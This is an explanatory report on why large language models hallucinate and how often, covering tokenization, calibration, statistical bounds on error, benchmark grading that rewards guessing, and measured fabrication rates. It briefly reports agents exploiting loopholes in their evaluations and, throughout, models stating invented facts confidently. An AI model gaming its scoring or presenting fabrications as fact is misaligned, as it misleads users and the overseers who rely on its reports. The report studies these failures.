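# Known failure modes of large language models, and how well models can report them

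## What a language model does and what counts as a failure mode

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until it predicts what comes next well, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, and the same systems that match specialists on graduate-level science questions fail at some basic tasks. Many of these failures recur under the same conditions in one model after another. Researchers and developers keep lists of them, but users often simply ask the model what it is bad at.

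### From prompt to answer

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked chatbots how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, telling them to answer only if they knew and to give just the number (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). The correct answer is one. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with answers as high as 6 and 7. Newer models have replaced all of these, but this error involves most of the mechanisms behind the failures described later in this report.

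The model receives text as numbers, not letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Developers derive the vocabulary, the full set of tokens, from a body of text before training and then keep it fixed, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, chooses tokens by how frequent they are. Companies split text differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) counts nine tokens for "antidisestablishmentarianism" in Claude and five in Gemini or Grok. DEEPSEEK might be split into DEEP and SEEK, and the two numbers don't show how many Ds those tokens contain. The model can only have learned their spelling indirectly, from training text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, uses the same point to introduce a better-known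 failure, the inability of models until recently to count the Rs in "strawberry".

From the tokens it receives, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. After "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

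P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To produce an answer, the software samples: it draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that marks the end.

As an invented example, suppose a model answering the DEEPSEEK question gives 60% probability to "2", 35% to "3" and 5% to everything else, including the right answer. If it were run ten times, there would be about a six in ten chance that every answer was 2 or 3. If it always chose the most probable token, it would consistently give the same wrong answer, "2".

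Training sets the probabilities. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to improve its predictions of the next token. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model approximates the distribution of its training text, meaning which pieces of text occur and in what proportions. Given the question about DEEPSEEK, a base model might well continue with another quiz question, since quiz questions tend to come in lists.

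Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, reward replies that human raters prefer, and reward correct answers when a computer can check them, as in mathematics, programming or counting letters. The weights stay fixed after training, so the model does not learn from the people who use it.

What a user types can guide the reply through the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) lists its usual contents as the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the current prompt. The model keeps no other state between messages. Windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to as many as a million, though *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) cautions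 that a model does not track everything in a long window equally well.

Kalai and colleagues asked for only the number, so the model could not write out intermediate steps. Developers train reasoning models to write such steps before answering. A reasoning model can spell the word as D, E, E, P, S, E, E, K, which makes counting much easier because the letters are then separate in the context window. The steps can also contain errors. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) reproduces one model's steps for "strawberry". The model first calls it an eight-letter word, then counts nine letters, then the correct ten, and then expresses doubt about whether it has the right word.

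Developers can also help a model avoid this error by giving it tools, which are software that carries out commands the model writes, such as a web search or a few lines of code. When asked about DEEPSEEK, the model writes an instruction to count the Ds, an ordinary program runs it, and the result, 1, enters the context window for the model to copy. Engineers call a model an AI agent when it uses tools in this way over many steps towards a goal. The model that answers "3" without tools and the system that answers "1" have the same weights, so a statement that "the model cannot count letters" needs to specify the set-up.

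### One wrong answer and a way of going wrong

A failure mode is a kind of error that recurs under conditions we can describe. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which presents an automatic method for diagnosing models, defines it more formally as a structured subset of a model's failure cases on which the model fails consistently. Miscounting letters when the prompt demands a bare number is a failure mode, because the condition is easy to state and repeated trials reproduced the failure. By contrast, a model that put 98% of its probability on the correct count would still be wrong about once in fifty runs, but that would be a single error that a user couldn't predict from the prompt.

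Some failure modes recur across models as well as across prompts. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested large and small models on command-line tasks and sorted the failed attempts by type. For every model, the most frequent failures included repeating steps, disregarding the task's specification and checking the result poorly, though the small models did all three considerably more often. Another language model, GPT-5, did the sorting, so the share of each type depends partly on its judgement.

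Names for failure modes need some caution because nobody observes the modes directly. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes the failure events that a test records, the labels under which researchers group them, and the underlying modes that the labels are meant to capture. The DEEPSEEK answers could be labelled "spelling" or "answering without working", and these labels lead to different predictions. If tokens hide the spelling, the model should also have trouble with rhymes and anagrams. Errors should become rare when the model may write out its steps if the lack of working is the cause. The two causes may also combine, and ten wrong numbers are not enough evidence to determine which label is better.

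A correct answer also doesn't show that a failure mode has gone. By November 2025, leading models gave the right number of Rs in "strawberry" when asked directly. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini getting slight variations wrong, including a misspelling with an extra R, and offers evidence that developers had explicitly trained recent models on the famous question. The examples are screenshots picked from a few attempts to trip the models up, so they show that the weakness survived but not how often it occurs. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) treats such cases as a subtler form of failure than plain poor performance, in which the model appears adequate but small changes to the question expose its instability.

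Lacking a capability is different from having a failure mode. A model without web search cannot supply a birthday that never appeared in its training text, and "I don't know" would be a good reply. It fails if it gives a date anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, again requesting an answer only if it was known. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

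An undesirable tendency concerns how a model uses the abilities it has. For example, an agent that can do a programming task properly may instead exploit a loophole in the scoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have been finding loopholes in their evaluations more often. The boundary between a missing ability and an undesirable tendency is open to dispute. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that develop the most advanced models, distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, or tendencies. It lists both hallucination and unreliable performance as propensities, alongside power-seeking. This classification is defensible. When a model doesn't know a birthday, it lacks knowledge, but its readiness to give a date anyway is a tendency, which developers can in principle change without supplying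 the missing date.

### Confidence and calibration

A wrong answer does less damage when the model states low confidence in it. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a user who relied on the stated confidence would have expected 20 errors but got 40.

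A model can be well calibrated and still inaccurate. If the model had assigned 60% confidence to each of the same answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated but still made all 40 errors. Kalai and colleagues observe that even a base model that had learned nothing about the language would count as calibrated on their measure if it spread its probability evenly over all possible texts.

A model's stated confidence can also match its average accuracy without helping the user judge individual answers. The 60 correct answers might consist of 50 sums out of 50 and 10 birthdays out of 50. A confidence of 60% on every question would match the overall result, but it wouldn't show the user that the sums are more reliable than the birthdays. To show that, the confidence has to rise and fall with the model's chance of being right on each question.

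### Three familiar failures

Popular accounts of language models tend to describe three failures: making things up (hallucination), losing track of an argument (logic drift), and doing badly outside the material they were trained on (blindness outside training domains). Researchers' classifications are often longer and divide the failures differently. For example, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists five limits, two of which concern retrieved documents and images.

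A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that its claimed source does not support. Some hallucinations contradict the prompt, such as a wrong count of the Ds in a word the prompt contains. Others contradict the training data or the outside world. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models without web access for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). No answer had the right title or year. Each answer looked like a correct one, so a reader is unlikely to catch the error without looking up the dissertation.

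"Logic drift" is an informal label, and the literature does not agree on what it covers. *Last Layer Logits to Logic* (2025) uses it narrowly, for answers that stray from the question and from a structured database of facts, and classes it as a type of hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, also classes "thought drift" as hallucination but acknowledges that its categories overlap. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists "multi-step reasoning drift" as one of fifteen separate failure modes. *Drift No More?* (2025) studies conversations and uses the term "context drift", while work it reviews uses "task drift" and "instruction drift".

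These names cover two things that researchers can measure. The first is the build-up of errors within a task. The model's output goes back into its context window, so a wrong intermediate result becomes the input to the next step. Testers can measure this by lengthening the task and tracking the success rate. The second is loss of consistency across a conversation, where the model drops an earlier instruction or contradicts an earlier fact. Testers can measure this by comparing later replies with what came before. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, and a single score for "drift" would hide the difference.

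Models usually perform worse on unfamiliar material but seldom fail completely, so "blindness outside training domains" is too strong a phrase. An input is called "out of distribution" when it is unlike those the model was trained on, whether in task, topic, date or language. An invented word in a letter-counting question is a small example, because there was no text about its spelling for the model to learn from. The label is hard to apply with certainty because few developers disclose their training data in any detail. An outsider who sees a model fail on an obscure topic often has to infer that the training data contained little about it, and the failure is weak evidence for that.

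### The model's own list

When asked about its weaknesses, a chatbot will readily produce a list, often with some version of these three entries. It generates the list the same way it generates the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, one token at a time, from probabilities it learned in training. The training text contains a great deal about the failures of language models, and post-training may also have shaped how the assistant describes itself. A model could therefore write a respectable list of its own weaknesses from what people have published about other models, and every item might be true.

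A model's list of its own weaknesses would be evidence about that model if the list varied with its actual behaviour, so that a model which miscounts letters mentioned this and one which doesn't left it out. If models with different weaknesses all give the same list, a reader learns something about language models in general but nothing about that particular model. The early evidence is discouraging. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found almost no correlation between models' direct predictions of their own behaviour and what they then did (r = +0.04, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Stated confidence in a single answer is a much narrower kind of self-report, but a tester can at least check it against the result, which isn't possible with "I may sometimes make mistakes" because that statement fits any model and any result.

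## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Researchers call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt, including any source the user supplied, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. If a company report gives the year's profit as £4 million and a model's summary gives £14 million, the error is intrinsic, and anyone can find it by checking the report. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an extrinsic example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). In November 2025, they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none responded that it didn't know or asked for more context.

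The two standards can conflict. If the company report gives the wrong profit, a summary that repeats the error is faithful to its source but false about the company. Anyone testing for hallucination therefore has to specify which standard they are using.

The PGGB example comes from the *Nature* version of a statistical argument that Kalai and colleagues first published in September 2025. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that later stages fail to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing.

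### Generating a statement and judging one

A model can state falsehoods by repeating errors in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining would still produce a model that states falsehoods even if every statement in that text were true.

The proof in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares generating a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, a yes-or-no problem called Is-It-Valid. Generating is harder, because a model that produces only valid statements has in effect rejected all the invalid ones. Judging is a classification problem, like sorting photographs into cats and dogs, and statisticians have known for decades what makes classifiers fail.

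To connect the two, they take a finite set of plausible statements and split it into valid statements, V, and errors, E. They then set up a test in which half the items come from true text and half are errors drawn at random from E. Any language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise as rejecting it. For any base model,

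error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items the model sorts wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, so it is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those statements in true text.

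The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Each error has a probability of 1/(2|E|) of being drawn as a test item, but a model that accepts the error would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. If valid statements that the model rejects make up 10% of true text, they make up 5% of the test, and a calibrated model gives about 10% of its own probability to statements it rejects. Nearly all of that 10% must go to errors, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one it rejects gets at most 1/|E|.

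If a model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly, each of the 365 dates gets 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies every true item on the test and no false ones, a misclassification rate of one half. Since the model accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

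A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would predict ordinary text very badly and its calibration error, δ, would be large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, when a model gives too much or too little total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling those probabilities up or down improves its predictions. Training tends to make that change. A base model that never erred would therefore have to be miscalibrated in this sense.

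The comparison with classification also helps predict which errors models will make. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, so large models seldom misspell words. Other errors occur because the model is a poor fit for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so if the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues also attribute miscounting the letters in DEEPSEEK to poor fit, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts them reliably. Birthdays follow no pattern, so even a better model could not infer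 one that is missing from its training text.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues estimate a base model's minimum error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from the singleton rate, the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

Birthdays that appear only once in the training text indicate how much the text leaves out. The model could in principle memorise those birthdays, but it has no information about people whose birthdays never appear, so any date it gives for them will almost always be wrong. An estimator devised by Alan Turing gives the approximate chance of encountering such a person. If 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen mentions of birthdays concern people who come up only once, the chance that the next mention concerns somebody new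 is about 20%. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* calls this chance the missing mass.

The full bound has correction terms:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability. The corrections are large when there are few training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum from these assumptions.

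The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others. Birthdays come close to this. Capital cities appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is about zero, so the bound gives no information about them, but models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to be mentioned many times, on authors' websites and in other people's bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low, yet made-up references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so a model can still get a fact wrong when the singleton rate is low.

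### Why a guess pays

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it lacks an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and no chance if it declines, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is.

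"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has another language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions give a 3 or 4 to replies that don't help in any meaningful way and a 5 or 6 to fair replies with some hallucinations, so a made-up answer may still score higher than an honest refusal. Benchmark scores affect models because developers use them to choose between training methods and between versions of a model. The size of this effect is harder to establish from outside a company, and developers can optimise for something else.

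The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Testers would choose a confidence threshold, t, and tell the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 text prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it can expect to lose 0.2 points and should decline. A threshold of 0.9 raises the cost of an error to 9 points, while a threshold of 0 brings back ordinary grading.

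The effect of the grading rule is easiest to see on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers and few incorrect ones, and the test marks a question "not attempted" if the model declines to answer it. In a post accompanying the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compared OpenAI's o4-mini with a small version of GPT-5. They repeated the comparison for the *Nature* paper, both with the original questions and with an added instruction to make a best guess.

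| Run and model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 post: o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| 2025 post: small GPT-5 | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| 2026 rerun: o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| 2026 rerun: small GPT-5 | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| 2026, told to guess: o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| 2026, told to guess: small GPT-5 | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the 2025 comparison, o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than the small GPT-5 but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would have scored −201 per 100 questions and the small GPT-5 −56, both lower than the 0 a model would have scored by declining every question.

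The last row shows the effect of telling the small GPT-5 to guess. It gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, of which only about 6 were correct. If its results on the questions it had already answered were much the same in both runs, roughly nine in ten of the answers it had withheld would have been wrong. The comparison also weakens the claim that models keep guessing because they are scored on accuracy, since OpenAI released a model that declined over half the questions even though this lowered its accuracy.

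In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty for wrong answers would change which methods developers have reason to adopt. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. On the ordinary test this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, and the other three models also lost accuracy. A developer aiming for a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would therefore leave the method out. When the questions included the scoring rule, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty, although at a penalty of zero the method was slightly different, and the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

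All four models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the double-checking, they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

### Recognising a name

Incentives may explain why a model tends to guess. Researchers who study models' internal computations have also found part of the mechanism by which a model answers one question and declines the next. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) studied Google's open Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components that people can interpret. Some components responded to names the model could recall facts about, and others responded to names it didn't recognise.

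To test whether these components affect the answer, the researchers altered them while the model ran. Doing so could make the model decline questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it did not know when it would otherwise have declined. The researchers had found the components in the base model, but altering them also changed when the chat version declined. This suggests that post-training used a recognition mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

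Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates components that suppress the refusal. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined to answer when the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up. When they artificially added a signal of familiarity, it began to invent facts about him.

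The same thing can happen without any interference. A name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact the user wants. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper by other people. This could also explain some of the errors covered by the statistical argument, since a person's name can occur thousands of times in the training text and their birthday only once.

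Artificially changing the recognition signal changed whether these models answered, which is good evidence that recognition influences that behaviour. The experiments don't establish how many everyday hallucinations come from faulty recognition. The models are also small and old by current standards, and a mechanism for recognising names would not explain a wrong sum or a miscounted letter.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

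Several papers claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) adapts diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to prove that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. Suppose somebody lists every possible model and every possible question, then defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. Further training does not help, because the improved model is also on the list.

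Mohsin and colleagues use the same construction and conclude that hallucination is pervasive. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which one definition of the truth makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proofs that hallucination is inevitable are valid, but they define the correct answers as whatever makes the models wrong. They show that there is some set of correct answers no model could fully reproduce, which doesn't mean that the facts of geography or medicine form such a set. Infinitely many errors can also be very rare in practice. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a billion words long, and a model could fail on all of them without affecting anyone. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* proves a theorem of this kind and also claims that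 the probability of hallucinating can be made very small.

The proofs also depend on counting refusals as failures. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates its version with the request "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating." Any sentence the model writes is wrong because the model has generated it, and the paper counts silence or refusal as failing the task. A model that declines has stated nothing false, though counting refusal as failure is a reasonable way to judge helpfulness. If "I don't know" were an acceptable reply to every question, a program that printed only those words would never hallucinate, and the theorem would not hold.

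An earlier proof, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), relies on calibration and introduced the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data. It did not allow for prompts or "I don't know" answers. Its definition of a fact is also unusual. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a statement counts as a fact if it can occur in the source of the training documents, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. It would count as a hallucinating model even if it only gave such statements a probability above zero.

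Kalai and colleagues argue that language models do not inevitably hallucinate. Their bound applies to calibrated base models, and post-training can leave a model uncalibrated. As a counterexample, they describe a system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations, such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates.

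*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines how large a class of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly if it must never hallucinate. Computability theory sets a limit, because no program can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop running. A system that never errs and always either answers or declines must therefore decline some of these questions, even though each has a definite answer. A system with the right records could answer every question about birthdays and dissertation titles, because this limit doesn't apply to them.

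A language model has to judge from its own internal signals when to decline a question, because it has no list of the questions it can answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that this judgment can be easier for a model that knows less. A small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in that language, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to work out each time whether it knows enough to answer.

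## How often models fabricate, and what search and abstention change

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, was among the most accurate models of its time on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the company Artificial Analysis. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis listed it as answering 54% of the questions correctly. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a 91% hallucination rate for it on the same test. The two figures are compatible because they are percentages of different totals.

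### One set of answers, several rates

Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Flash answered 54 correctly and missed 46. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by the 46 misses, and 91% of 46 is about 42. In the other 4 cases the model declined or gave only a partial answer. The same 42 wrong answers produce quite different rates:

| Denominator | Questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
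| All questions | 100 | 42% |
| Answers given, if the other 4 were all refusals | 96 | 44% |
| Questions the model did not answer correctly | 46 | 91% |

Someone who wants to know how often a model will mislead them needs one of the first two rates. The third measures how often the model answers wrongly rather than declining when it lacks the correct answer, and it can rise even as the model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its third rate is 50%. If its developers then teach it the answers to the 25 questions it declined, it gets 75 right and 25 wrong, and the third rate rises to 100% although the model makes no more false statements than before.

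These rates also depend on whether the test lets the model decline to answer. When Kalai and colleagues told the small GPT-5 to guess on SimpleQA, the share of questions it got wrong rose from about 21% to 77%.

The choice of questions can matter even more. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family without web search on LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics. On the paper's own test, the GPT-5 models of August 2025 had rates between 65% and 85%, also without search. Harder questions and a stricter definition of an error explain part of that gap.

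### Checking the source and the claim

The HalluHard test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. All the papers date from 2023 or earlier, so they could have been in the models' training data. The programming questions cover Python, R and two less common languages, Scala and Elixir. Another language model plays the user and writes follow-up questions, for three turns in all. Every question except the programming ones includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

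Software built around GPT-5-mini then breaks the answers into single claims, searches for each cited source and reads its full text where it can, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists and matches the citation, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists and the citation is correct, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time, so looking up the title alone would not have caught the error.

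HalluHard's hallucination rate is the number of failed claims divided by the number of claims checked, with statements of uncertainty excluded from both counts. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three subjects where answers cite sources, and drew five claims from each answer, up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the software judges each answer as a whole and fails it for a single invented package or function, such as a call to `pandas.read_jsonl`, which doesn't exist. The average reported for each model somewhat awkwardly combines three rates per claim with one rate per answer.

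HalluHard's checks are strict: a legal citation fails if the year or page is wrong, and a claim fails the content check if the source supports only part of it. Much of what it counts as hallucination is therefore less serious than a made-up case or paper. The automatic verdicts are also imperfect. Two postgraduates labelled just over 120 claims from the research questions, and the software agreed with their consensus on 97% of the verdicts about sources but only 87.9% of those about content. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts, so some of the software's disagreement with them comes from the difficulty of the task.

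The average rate fell with model size, from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. When the full model reasoned before answering, its rate was 64.8%. More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed near 45% at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models at higher effort tend to write longer answers with more references, so they have more chances to be wrong.

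In the three cited subjects, the rates rose over the conversation, partly because models repeated their own bad citations. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. In programming, the rates fell because the follow-up questions tended to narrow from building something to fixing one function.

### What web search removes

Fan and colleagues tested two of the strongest models with and without web search. The figures are hallucination rates in per cent.

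| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The effect of search varied by model and subject, which a single overall figure would hide. Search halved the average fabrication rate for Opus 4.5, but nearly all of that gain came from research and medicine, and its programming answers got slightly worse. For GPT-5.2, search halved the rate in programming but brought no improvement in law.

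Checking references and content separately shows which errors search removes. On the research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, reference errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but content errors fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. The content errors include the claims with bad references, so subtracting those leaves the claims that cite a real source for something it doesn't establish. These made up a little over half of Opus 4.5's failed claims without search. With search, they made up about three quarters of Opus 4.5's failed claims and nearly nine tenths of GPT-5.2's. Search removed most of the invented papers, but the remaining errors were harder to notice because the link opens and the title is right.

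Fan and colleagues suspect this is because a paper's title appears in many places on the web, while its detailed findings often appear only in the full text. Search did not entirely solve that problem, since many papers are available mainly as PDFs and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. Claude also cited more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, which likely explains some of the difference in their rates of content errors. If so, Claude's rate is lower partly because it used sources that are easier to read, and a user who needs the original research may not benefit from the lower rate.

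Search works far better when a question has one short, undisputed answer. GPT-5 with reasoning and search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and an estimated 3% of the test's answer key is faulty, so there is hardly any room left to improve. Legal research questions are less clear-cut. Specialised legal products use retrieval-augmented generation, which retrieves documents from a legal database and places them in the model's context window before it answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such products. Those systems are now old, and the rates can't be compared with HalluHard's because the scoring differs, though HalluHard took most of its legal questions from the same article.

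### Obscure subjects and invented ones

A high rate on HalluHard could mean that models invent things freely, or that precise claims about little-known papers are hard to get right. To separate these explanations, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions. In art and in research, half the questions were about real but obscure items, such as a painting shown by a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations, and half were about items that do not exist. For example, the researchers asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", by an artist they made up. The questions about real and invented items used the same templates.

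The models fabricated more about the real items and were more likely to decline when asked about an invented painting or paper. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure title has left enough of a trace in the training data to make the question look answerable, but too little to supply the answer, whereas an invented title has no consistent trace. This fits the experiments on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name could suppress a refusal. It also fits the incentive to guess, because a guess about a real painting has some chance of being right.

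The comparison used only 50 questions of each kind in each of the two subjects, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Even so, it matters for anyone who tests a model by asking about something they made up, because a model can pass that test and still fabricate details about a real but minor painter or a rarely cited paper, where users are least able to spot the error.

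Reasoning changed how often models declined to answer, but the direction differed between developers. GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often when it reasoned, especially on the obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to decline less often.

### Scoring knowledge and abstention together

A low hallucination rate is easy to achieve by declining everything, and a high accuracy score conceals the wrong answers. AA-Omniscience tries to deal with both problems. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, taken from academic and industry sources. Its main measure is a net score:

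net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

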